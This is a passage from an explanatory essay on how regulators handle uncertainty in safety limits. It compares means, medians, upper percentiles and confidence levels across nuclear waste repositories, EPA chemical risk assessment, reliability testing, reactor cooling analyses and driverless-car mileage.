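NIRS, an antinuclear group that opposed the 2005 proposal, said the computer simulations gave a mean dose of about 600 millirem per year, roughly three times the median of about 200. It accused EPA of choosing the median to keep the site "licensable". These figures are rounded, come from an opponent, and predate the Energy Department's licence application of June 2008, so they do not show whether the repository described in the application would have met the final rule.

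The table applies four possible rules to these figures. The last column gives the highest median dose each rule would allow if the mean is always three times the median.

| Rule | Projected dose | Result | Highest median dose allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of at most 350 (2005 proposal) | 200 | Meets the limit | 350 |
| Mean of at most 350 | 600 | Exceeds the limit | 117 |
| Median of at most 100 | 200 | Exceeds the limit | 100 |
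| Mean of at most 100 (2008 rule) | 600 | Exceeds the limit | 33 |

Either change alone would have made these projections fail. Changing from the median to the mean made the rule 3 times as strict, and lowering the limit made it 3.5 times as strict, so the final rule was 10.5 times as strict as the proposal. If the projections had been more uncertain, with an error factor above about 13.5 on a lognormal distribution, changing to the mean would have tightened the rule more than lowering the limit did.

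If the doses followed a lognormal distribution, a mean of 600 and a median of 200 millirem per year would imply an error factor of about 11 and a 95th percentile of about 2,300. NIRS gave a lower ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, associating a median of 350 with doses of 2,000 to "the 5% of people most exposed". At that ratio, a median of 200 would put the 95th percentile at about 1,100. Both estimates of the 95th percentile are far above 350. All the simulated doses are for the same hypothetical person, so the 2,000 is presumably a dose that this person has a 5% chance of exceeding, not the dose that one resident in twenty will receive.

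EPA's calculations suggest that the choice between mean and median may matter most in the distant future. EPA used a simplified model in which just enough waste packages had failed to produce a mean dose of 15 millirem per year after 10,000 years. It then ran the model to the time of the peak dose with no further package failures. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles grew about a hundredfold. If this refers to their ratio, an error factor of 3 at 10,000 years would grow to 30, and the mean would rise from 1.25 to 8.5 times the median. If it refers to the difference between them, part of the growth could reflect higher doses. EPA took the result as support for treating the later period differently. If the ratio grew that much, the result is also a reason not to use the median for that period, because the median would leave out most of the expected dose.

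### Confidence in the mean at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements from nuclear weapons work. EPA limits the total radioactivity that may escape from it over 10,000 years. EPA describes the requirement as at most a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the release limits, and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times those limits.

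The operator calculates a curve that shows the chance of exceeding each level of release. It repeats the calculation for many random draws of the uncertain inputs, which gives a family of curves like those from an earthquake study (EPA, 2006). Under *Results of performance assessments*, part of the plant's certification rule (40 CFR 194), the operator must show with at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean of all the possible curves meets the requirement.

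The 95% confidence requirement covers only the error from estimating the mean with a limited number of random draws. It does not limit the 95th percentile of the risk. For example, suppose the chance of exceeding the release limits is 1% for nine-tenths of the possible input values and 30% for the other tenth. The true mean is 3.9%. In a typical batch of 300 draws, the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws, is about 0.5 percentage points. The upper 95% confidence bound on the mean is therefore about 4.7%, well below the permitted 10%. The plant passes, even though the 95th percentile of the risk is 30%, three times the limit on the mean. With 30,000 draws, the confidence bound falls to 4.0%, but the 95th percentile remains at 30%, because more draws make the estimate of the mean more precise without reducing the uncertainty about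 the repository.

Sampling error can be serious when a few unlikely input values account for most of the mean. Suppose 1% of the possible values give a 20% chance of exceeding ten times the release limits, and the rest give no chance. The mean chance is 0.2%, twice the permitted 0.1%. But there is a 37% chance that 100 random draws will miss the dangerous values. The calculated mean and its standard error would then both be zero, so the repository would seem to comply with no sampling uncertainty.

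The rule has a separate safeguard against this. The Code of Federal Regulations requires enough curves for the highest one to have at least a 95% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile of all possible curves, both at the release limits and at ten times those limits. With independent draws, that takes 299 curves, because the chance that all of them fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. But 299 draws would still miss a value with a credence of 1 in 1,000 about 74% of the time.

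A similar confidence requirement could have addressed part of EPA's worry about extreme simulations at Yucca Mountain. For a lognormal distribution whose mean is three times its median, the standard error after 300 simulations is about 16% of the mean. To show with 95% confidence that the true mean was within the 100-millirem limit, the Energy Department would then need a calculated mean of about 79 millirem or less. With 30,000 simulations, the calculated mean could be as high as 97. However, running more simulations would not correct the mean if the model itself exaggerates the highest doses.

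## Toxic chemicals: EPA's use of upper-percentile estimates

EPA uses a mean dose to judge the Yucca Mountain repository, but deliberately high estimates of risk to judge polluted industrial sites. Its Superfund programme cleans up the most contaminated sites in the United States. For each site, the agency estimates how much the chemicals there increase a highly exposed person's lifetime chance of developing cancer. If the increase is below 1 in 10,000, EPA generally requires no clean-up, unless the site causes other kinds of harm or breaks another standard. When clean-up is required, EPA aims to bring the added risk to between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, with 1 in a million as the starting point.

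### From a contaminated well to a cancer risk

The analyst multiplies the concentration of the chemical by a person's intake and by the chemical's potency. For drinking water:

- daily dose = concentration × litres per day × days per year × years / (body weight × days in a 70-year lifetime)
- cancer risk = daily dose × potency

Potency, which regulators call the slope factor, is the extra lifetime risk for each milligram of the chemical taken in per kilogram of body weight per day. The table gives figures for a hypothetical well. Both columns assume a 70 kg person who drinks the water 350 days a year.

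| Input | Cautious value | Typical value or best estimate | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (micrograms per litre) | 6 | 4 | Few water samples |
| Water drunk (litres per day) | 2 | 1 | Some people drink more |
| Years at the address | 30 | 9 | Some people stay longer |
| Potency | 0.05 | 0.02 | Doubt about the chemical |
| Lifetime cancer risk | 3.5 in a million | 0.14 in a million | |

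The cautious intake and duration are defaults from EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III*, a 2001 guide to probabilistic assessment that the agency still offers on its website. In 2014 EPA changed its defaults for adults to an intake of 2.5 litres a day, a duration of 26 years and a body weight of 80 kg. Using these values would lower this estimate by about 5%.

For the concentration, EPA uses a 95% upper confidence limit on the average, calculated from the samples by a method that gives a value above the true average 95% of the time. With four times as many samples, the margin between the limit and the measured average would roughly halve, and the limit in the example would fall from 6 to about 5. EPA uses the same limit in its estimates for a typical resident, so even those are a little cautious.

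The intake and duration describe a "reasonable maximum exposure", which EPA defines as the highest exposure it can reasonably expect at a site. The analyst combines high values for some inputs with average values for others, such as body weight. The result has no fixed percentile, so it could describe the 90th percentile of residents or the 99.9th. In a probabilistic assessment, a computer instead simulates thousands of residents with different habits. The official who decides on the clean-up then picks a percentile between the 90th and the 99.9th, normally starting with the 95th.

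Potency is the least certain input. Toxicologists usually have to infer the effect of small doses from tumours in animals that received very large ones. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), EPA at the time fitted a curve to the data and then used the steepest low-dose slope that the data did not rule out at the 95% confidence level. The resulting potency was usually two or three times the best-fitting value, and occasionally several orders of magnitude higher. Under EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, analysts typically start from a lower confidence limit on the dose that causes tumours in, say, 10% of animals, and draw a straight line from there to zero. If that limit is 2 milligrams per kilogram per day, the potency is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, which is again an upper bound.

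The confidence limit covers only the statistical error in the experiment. It does not cover uncertainty about the linear model or about the conversion from animals to people. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that a linear model often gives risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models do. Scaling doses by surface area instead of weight raised the estimated risk about 6-fold for rat data and 13-fold for mouse data. (EPA has since adopted a compromise, with factors of about 4 and 7.) An upper-bound potency is therefore not the 95th percentile of a distribution that includes all the uncertainty, and the true potency may be zero or above the bound.

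### Percentiles of people and percentiles of belief

The cautious risk estimate for the well is 25 times the typical one. Differences between residents account for a factor of 6.7, and uncertainty about the water and the chemical accounts for the remaining factor of 3.75. An upper percentile of residents identifies a highly exposed person, whereas an upper percentile of the uncertainty distribution expresses how sure the analyst is that the true risk is no higher.

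Suppose two sites have 1,000 residents each, and an analyst gives the 95th percentile of risk at both as 5 in 100,000. At the first site, everyone has the same exposure but the chemical's potency is uncertain, so there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 residents face a higher risk and a 95% chance that none do. At the second, the potency is known but people drink different amounts of the contaminated water, so 50 residents certainly face a higher risk. Toxicological research could change the estimate at the first site, but it would not lower the risk to those 50 people at the second.

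At most sites, risk varies between residents and is also uncertain. Suppose a resident with median exposure faces a risk of 1 in a million if the potency has its median value. Exposure varies between residents with an error factor of 3, and the potency is uncertain with an error factor of 10. For a resident at the 95th percentile of exposure, the median estimate of risk is 3 in a million, the mean is 8 and the 95th percentile is 30. If the analyst instead combines the variation and the uncertainty in one distribution, its 95th percentile is 13 in a million. The figures of 3, 13 and 30 in a million could each be called "the 95th percentile risk", but only the first meets a limit of 10 in a million.

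EPA warns analysts against mixing the two spreads in one distribution. Its 2001 guide describes a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws values for the uncertain quantities, and the inner loop draws residents. The analyst can then report, for example, that 10% of residents probably face a risk above 1 in a million, and that she is 95% sure no more than 20% do.

But when EPA assesses human health, it uses a single value for potency in these simulations. It discourages analysts from developing a potency distribution for one site, because that would need national agreement on each chemical. The upper-bound potency raises every resident's estimated risk, so the 95th percentile from a Superfund simulation is not purely a percentile of people, though it may look like one.

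The guide also blurs the distinction when it explains how to choose the percentile. An official who thinks the inputs overstate the risk may choose the 90th percentile of residents, and one who thinks they understate it may choose the 98th or 99th. In a hypothetical example in the guide, the risk is 0.92 in a million at the 90th percentile and 1.2 in a million at the 95th, so the choice between them determines whether the site meets a target of 1 in a million. Using the same percentile at every site and correcting the risk estimate for any bias in the inputs would be clearer.

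### What happens when cautious values are multiplied

Suppose three independent factors follow lognormal distributions with the same σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm). Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a value whose logarithm is 3 × 1.645σ above the logarithm of the product's median. But high values of one factor tend to coincide with ordinary values of the others, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √3 × σ. The multiplied 95th percentiles are therefore 3 × 1.645 / √3 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, which is the 99.8th percentile for any σ.

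In this table, the median of the product is 1.

| Error factor of each input | Three 95th percentiles multiplied | 95th percentile of the product | Mean of the product | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 72nd |
| 5 | 125 | 16 | 4.2 | 80th |
| 10 | 1,000 | 54 | 19 | 89th |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 130,000 | 99th |

If each factor has an error factor of 5, an analyst who wanted 95% confidence would get an estimate about eight times too high and 30 times the mean. Compounding is weaker when one factor is much more uncertain than the others. With error factors of 20, 2 and 2, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives a result near the 99th percentile. EPA also reduces compounding by mixing high and average exposure values. If some factors describe variation among people and others describe uncertainty about the true values, the 99.8th percentile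 is not a percentile of either the population or the uncertainty.

### The case against upper bounds

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that risk assessors were compounding caution in this way without telling the officials who relied on them. If an assessor uses twice the expected value for each of five independent factors, the final estimate is 32 times the expected risk. They cited an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that considered two values for each of three factors. The highest resulting risk estimate, which standard procedure would have used, was 35,000 times the lowest.

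Upper-percentile estimates can rank chemicals in the wrong order because they overstate some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and analysts overestimate A's risk 2-fold and B's 10-fold. B then appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who replaces B with A increases the risk.

Nichols and Zeckhauser give EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol as a real example. Opponents objected that the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air. For lead, it counted only effects documented near current exposure levels, and its estimate of deaths from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. These choices biased the comparison towards controlling benzene, but lead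 still came out as much the larger problem and EPA went ahead with the reduction.

The same mismatch arises between EPA's estimates for radiation and for chemicals. Overy and Richardson (1995), in *Regulation of Radiological and Chemical Carcinogens*, point out that the agency has best estimates of radiation risk from large studies of exposed people but uses upper bounds for many chemicals. A risk limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore tends to give much more protection from a chemical than from radiation.

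Nichols and Zeckhauser also objected that upper bounds build a policy choice into the scientific estimate. Accountable officials should decide how much to spend on avoiding an uncertain cancer risk, but EPA usually gave them only the "plausible upper bound". Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report a range of estimates with a probability for each, and officials to base most decisions on the mean. If people dread cancer more than other deaths, officials can give a cancer death more weight without overstating its probability.

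In the main example, chemical A poses a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of posing a risk of 1 in 1,000. B's mean risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's, but a cautious assessor would assume that B poses the 1 in 1,000 risk and choose A. B is the better choice even for a risk-averse person, because one person either gets cancer or does not, and B makes cancer less likely.

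### Finkel's defence and the National Academies' advice

Adam Finkel, a risk analyst who became director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, disputed the charge of overcaution, both in the Discover article *Who's Exaggerating?* and in more technical work. He argued that when uncertainty is skewed, the mean can itself be very high, so replacing an upper bound with it may lower the estimate much less than critics expect. For a single lognormal factor, the 95th percentile is at most about four times the mean, and less if the uncertainty is very wide.

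Finkel's point is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace upper bounds with "most likely" values, but Nichols and Zeckhauser had rejected those too. It also does not justify multiplying upper-percentile values together. For three factors with error factors between 3 and 10, the product of the 95th percentiles is 14 to 53 times the mean of the product. Finkel's point matters most for potency, where the uncertainty is widest.

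He also argued that standard assessments omit factors that would raise the risk, such as differences in people's susceptibility. EPA's usual method for cancer made no explicit allowance for these differences. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Academies committee that included Finkel suggested assuming, in the absence of better data, that a person at the 95th percentile of susceptibility has 25 times the median person's risk. If risk is lognormally distributed, the average across the population is then 6.8 times the median. If a best estimate of potency describes the median person, an upper bound 2.5 times that estimate would still understate the average risk by a factor of 2.7.

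The committee advised EPA to keep its default assumptions but to state them openly, including the unspoken ones, and to set clear standards for the evidence needed to depart from them. It also wanted analysts to separate variability between people from uncertainty, and to match the effort they put into both to the decision. These changes would remove much of the secrecy that Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to without requiring EPA to use a mean. A cautious estimate can still serve as an inexpensive first screen, because a site that passes even with high values needs no further study, but it is a poor basis for ranking the sites and chemicals that fail.

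### The 2026 change in EPA policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science". EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists openness about error and uncertainty among the order's nine principles. In an April memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA's deputy administrator Fotouhi (2026) applied the order to the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the agency's central programme for toxicity values since 1985. He moved the work of estimating hazard and potency to the offices that regulate air, water, chemicals and waste, and told them to review past decisions that had used IRIS values.

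Fotouhi's criticism resembles that of 1986. He objects that conservative assumptions "stacked on top of each other" can produce supposedly safe levels far below natural ones. His example is ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, whose IRIS value critics put at least 10,000 times below levels that occur naturally in the body. He attributes a factor of up to five to the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit. Even removing both would therefore close only a small part of that gap. (A limit on added exposure can also reasonably be lower than the natural level, which may itself carry some risk.)

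The memo prescribes no statistic to replace the upper confidence limit. Each office will make its own judgements, for example about the shape of the dose-response curve and how large a safety factor to apply. In the Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected*, former EPA officials warned that offices could use inconsistent methods for the same chemical. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to solve this problem by using the mean everywhere. If one office adopts best estimates while another keeps upper bounds, comparisons between their risks will become less reliable. State and tribal regulators must also decide whether to keep standards based on IRIS values or develop their own, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

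## Confidence levels for proving a failure rate by test or experience

EPA's confidence limit on a chemical's potency comes from counting tumours. An engineer testing a safety device often has no failures to count, because a good device may pass the whole test. She can't conclude that it will never fail, but she can rule out high failure probabilities. The confidence level describes how firmly she can rule them out.

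### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a device fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the tester makes n large enough that a device exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, so n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

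For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test takes about 3/p trials.

In classical statistics, the 95% confidence level describes the test, which would wrongly pass at most one in twenty devices whose failure probability is at or above the limit. The probability that a particular device is good also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. A simple starting belief is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives a mean estimate of 1/(n + 2) for the failure probability.

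The table shows how many failure-free trials each rule requires for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

| Rule | Failure-free trials | Mean under a uniform prior after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% confidence (close to the median) | 693 | 1.44 in 1,000 |
| Mean under a uniform prior | 998 | 1.00 in 1,000 |
| 70% confidence | 1,204 | 0.83 in 1,000 |
| 90% confidence | 2,302 | 0.43 in 1,000 |
| 95% confidence | 2,995 | 0.33 in 1,000 |

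A regulator who asks for 95% confidence therefore requires three times as much testing as one who uses the mean, and one who asks for 70% requires only a fifth more than with the mean. These differences are small compared with those for a reactor or a repository, where the spread comes mostly from judgement.

The gap narrows further when failures have been observed. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, uses the example of 10 failures in 100 million hours, an estimated rate of 100 failures per billion hours. The upper limit is about 125 at 70% confidence and 170 at 95%, a ratio of 1.4. With no failures in the same time, the limits would be 12 and 30, a ratio of 2.5.

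A record without failures puts an upper bound on the failure probability but gives little information about how far below that bound it lies. Jeffreys's prior, another common default, gives a mean half that of the uniform prior, however long the test. Even after 2,995 trials without a failure, a device has only an even chance, under a uniform prior, of completing another 2,995 without one.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that nobody changes the device afterwards. If the trials came in groups of ten that were nearly identical, 3,000 of them would count as only 300, and the limit at 95% confidence would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

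### Industrial safety systems and aircraft

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sorts these systems into four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a system that rarely has to act must have an average probability of failure on demand below 1 in 100. The average is taken over time, because a hidden fault becomes more likely as time passes since the last inspection.

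The standard generally calls for failure rates with a confidence level of at least 70%. It is stricter for designers who rely on field experience under Route 2H, an option that allows simpler hardware. *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H*, published by exida, a company that certifies such equipment, quotes the requirement. Designers must estimate the average and uncertainty of every failure rate, then improve the system until there is more than 90% confidence that it meets its target. The standard also gives figures at 95% confidence for equipment that qualifies on its operating history alone.

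The choice between 70% and 90% confidence can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a company has used a type of shutdown valve for 100 valve-years without a dangerous failure. It inspects each valve once a year, so the average probability of failure on demand is about half the yearly failure rate. At 70% confidence, the failure rate is at most 1.2 per 100 valve-years, so the average probability is at most 0.6 in 100 and the valve meets level 2. At 90% confidence, the rate is at most 2.3 per 100 valve-years, so the average probability is at most 1.15 in 100 and the valve does not meet level 2.

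Civil aviation sets its limits without a confidence level. Under US and European guidance, a system failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft should have an average probability per flight hour of about 1 in a billion or less. The average is the number of such failures that engineers predict over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flying hours. It therefore averages over the chance variation between old and new aircraft and between long and short flights. The definition doesn't specify how to treat uncertainty in the failure rates themselves.

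Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or about 1 per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and set the limit for each by dividing that rate equally among them. They could divide it this way because the average rates of the individual failures add up to the average total rate, as mean frequencies do in a reactor PRA.

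Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in a billion per flight hour at 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours, so engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure rates and the number of independent parts that would have to fail together. A confidence level on the component data would cover only part of the uncertainty, because the calculation also assumes that the parts fail independently.

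### Reactor cooling and the 59 computer runs

The NRC uses mean values for a reactor's overall risk but an upper percentile for one accident, the loss of cooling water when a large pipe breaks. Emergency pumps then have to keep the fuel's metal cladding from overheating. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the federal rule as of July 2026, limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F. An owner who calculates the temperature realistically has to allow for uncertainty, so that there is a "high level of probability" of staying within the rule's limits. The owner may instead use an older method with prescribed pessimistic assumptions.

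The rule gives no number for "high". In NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the staff accepted 95%, mainly for consistency with engineering practice in similar calculations. An owner who could justify a normal distribution for the temperature could add two standard deviations to the best estimate. The result is nearly the 98th percentile, and the staff treated the margin above the 95th as an allowance for uncertainty about the distribution. This method did not require a confidence level.

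Owners now commonly meet the requirement with a test called 95/95. The analyst simulates the accident many times with randomly drawn inputs, such as the fuel's heat conductivity, and has to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay within the limit. The share of runs corresponds to a percentile of the calculated temperature, while the confidence level accounts for sampling error in a limited number of runs. The operator of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant needs confidence in a computed mean for the same reason.

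The number of runs comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941, by the same reasoning as the 299 curves for that repository. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the highest of n random runs is above the 95th percentile with probability

1 − 0.95^n

The confidence level, 1 − 0.95^n, reaches 95% at n = 59, so the design passes if the highest of 59 temperatures is below 2,200°F. This is the zero-failure formula with p = 0.05, counting a run above the limit as a failure.

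A good design can fail this test by bad luck. If 1% of all possible runs exceed the limit, which is five times better than the test requires, 59 runs contain no such run only 55% of the time. By doing more runs, the analyst can allow a few to exceed the limit and keep the same 95% confidence:

| Runs | Runs that may exceed the limit | Chance of passing if 1% of possible runs exceed it |
|---|---|---|
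| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The analyst has to choose the number of runs in advance. If 5% of a design's possible runs exceed the limit, the design has only about a 5% chance of passing one set of 59 runs. But if the analyst can discard a failed set and start again, the chance of a pass within ten attempts rises to 39%.

Running a simulation more times does not correct an error in it. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper on this use of Wilks's method, examines what an analyst can claim about a real reactor when the code is imperfect, and concludes that the approach remains robust. That conclusion is reasonable when the analyst can describe the scatter in the predictions, but if the code leaves out a physical effect, the 95% confidence has no obvious meaning.

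The 95th percentile also does not reflect how hot the remaining 5% of runs get. This matters less than it would in a safety goal because the calculation assumes a pipe has already broken. If large breaks happen once in 100,000 years and 5% of them overheat the fuel, they cause overheating with a frequency of 5 in 10 million per year. This rarity is a better reason for accepting 95% than consistency with past practice, but it is a weaker reason for small breaks, which are more common. The NRC staff applied 95% to small breaks too, arguing that their risk depends much more on whether equipment works and operators recognise what has happened.

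The 95% requirement remained in place through 2025, but the limits it applies to may change. In July of that year, the Federal Register (2025) described a petition asking the NRC to replace the limits on temperature and oxidation with limits on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% in a small break and 10% in a large one. Both existing limits were still in the rule a year later.

In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a voluntary alternative as part of a much larger revision. It would relax the required assumptions for breaks above a certain size, which are very rare, and would let owners keep the present criteria or adopt new performance-based ones. Owners who make changes under the alternative would have to show that core damage and large early releases become at most very slightly more frequent. The decision would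 then depend partly on the mean risk as well as on the 95th percentile of a temperature. The proposal was apparently still pending in early October 2026, when the NRC completed a separate rule on data from demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes the separate rule as the first major reactor rule finished under the executive order behind both.

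### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a lower death rate, a company would have to drive them 3.0 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly 100 deaths.

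Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven about that far. It had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. It had added 50 million in three months, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

But the record includes a death. *Data*, a June 2026 news article on Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. With one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, because the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance in spring 2027 if no one else died.

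Whether such a death should count is debatable, since the Waymo seems to have done little to cause it. Many of the company's crashes are like this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that had injured someone or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. But the human death rate includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so leaving out crashes that were not Waymo's fault would bias the comparison in its favour. Counting a single event as a failure changes the required distance by 160 million miles, so the definition of a failure matters as much as the confidence level.

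The evidence on less serious crashes is much better. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies roughly 64 crashes, enough to put the 95% upper limit at about 1.6 per million. Waymo's crash rate would therefore be lower than the human rate whether the comparison used the mean, the median or the upper limit.

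By Waymo's own calculation, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Deaths are probably also rarer, but this assumes that they fall roughly in line with serious injuries. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

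The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi service. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, covers places with almost no snow, and cannot adjust for some differences, such as the time of day. The formula also treats all the miles as trials of one unchanging driver, but they go back to 2019 and Waymo has changed its software many times since.

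### From a confidence level to a mean

An engineer may also have to turn a confidence statement into a mean, for example to enter the failure probability of a reactor's protection software into a PRA. Suppose she knows only that an assessor is 95% confident that this probability is below 1 in 1,000. The remaining 5% of the assessor's belief could lie anywhere above that.

Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues, who work on the reliability of safety-critical software, developed a way to handle such partial beliefs. Let ε be the claimed limit and x the doubt that the failure probability is below it. The mean is highest if the failure probability is ε whenever the claim is right and 1 whenever it is wrong:

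mean ≤ (1 − x) × ε + x × 1 = ε + x − εx

For ε = 0.001 and x = 0.05, the bound is 0.001 + 0.05 − 0.00005, or about 5.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt, x. If the engineer entered 0.001 into the PRA as the mean, she could be understating the mean by a factor of 51. Tightening the claim to 1 in a million would hardly help, because the bound would still be 5.0%. The assessor could guarantee a mean of no more than 1 in 1,000 by being 99.95% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, but very few people can justify that much confidence in anything.

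In the earlier table, a test at 95% confidence left a mean of only 0.33 in 1,000 because the tester had the trial results. A device that fails every time could not have survived 2,995 trials, so the remaining failure rates above 1 in 1,000 are only slightly above it. The bare statement "95% confident" does not include this information. It may be based on a review of the code or trust in the developers, neither of which rules out a disastrous flaw.

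In 2011 Bishop and his colleagues added failure-free experience to the calculation. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the record to update every starting belief consistent with what the assessor has said, and keeps the worst result. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to robots whose catastrophic failures are too rare to observe. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001. That belief alone guarantees only that the mean is below 10.1%.

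The table shows how the worst-case mean falls for an assessor who starts with 95% confidence in 0.001.

| Failure-free trials | Worst-case mean | Mean under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.28% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.010% |

Ten successful trials lower the worst-case mean by a factor of 18. A flaw that makes failure certain would show up on the first trial, and one that makes it 50% likely would almost certainly show up within ten. After n successful trials, the flaws that add most to the mean have a failure probability of roughly 1/n. These flaws are serious but could have escaped notice, and they add less as n grows.

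The worst-case mean never falls below 0.1%, however long the record. The assessor said only that the failure probability was probably below 0.1%, so the worst case puts it just under that figure, and 10,000 trials without failure cannot lower it unless she considered a lower value credible beforehand. If she had also been 50% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01%, the worst-case mean after 10,000 trials would be about 0.013%.

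Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to assessors who state their confidence in any number of ranges. They calculate the worst-case probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands, even if it has already failed a few times. As the ranges become finer, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

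The initial confidence has to come from evidence other than the trials. An engineer who derives 95% confidence from 3,000 trials and then updates on the same 3,000 has counted them twice. Salako and Muhammad list suitable sources, such as operation in other settings, analysis of reused code, and the quality of the development process. Weighing any of these takes judgement, so the result depends on how well the assessor can judge her own confidence, but she has to judge only a few figures, not a whole distribution.

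They also stress that a starting belief is conservative only for a particular question. The belief that gives the highest mean may not give the highest 95th percentile, so an assessor has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit before looking for the worst case. The method is also sensitive to the assumption that trials are independent. In earlier work they cite, small departures from independence significantly affected the results.

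## Worst-case and minimax-regret rules

If an assessor is 95% confident in one limit, a worst-case mean can be calculated. Experts sometimes cannot agree even on that. They may all accept that the chance of a disaster lies between 0.01% and 10%, but have no good reason to give any part of that range more weight than another. Without weights, the range has no mean, median or 95th percentile to compare with a safety goal. Some decision rules need only the range, and others use a set of distributions instead of one.

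Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, studied a worst-case rule now called maximin. The decision-maker finds the worst result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is best. Wald thought the rule reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

Leonard Savage, whose conditions for consistent choice support the mean, also suggested a rule for people without a distribution. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of that choice, and the rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, writes w(c, s) for the welfare that option c produces if s is the true state of the world. The two rules are then:

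- maximin: choose the c with the highest value of min over s of w(c, s)
- minimax regret: choose the c with the lowest value of max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)], where d runs through all the options

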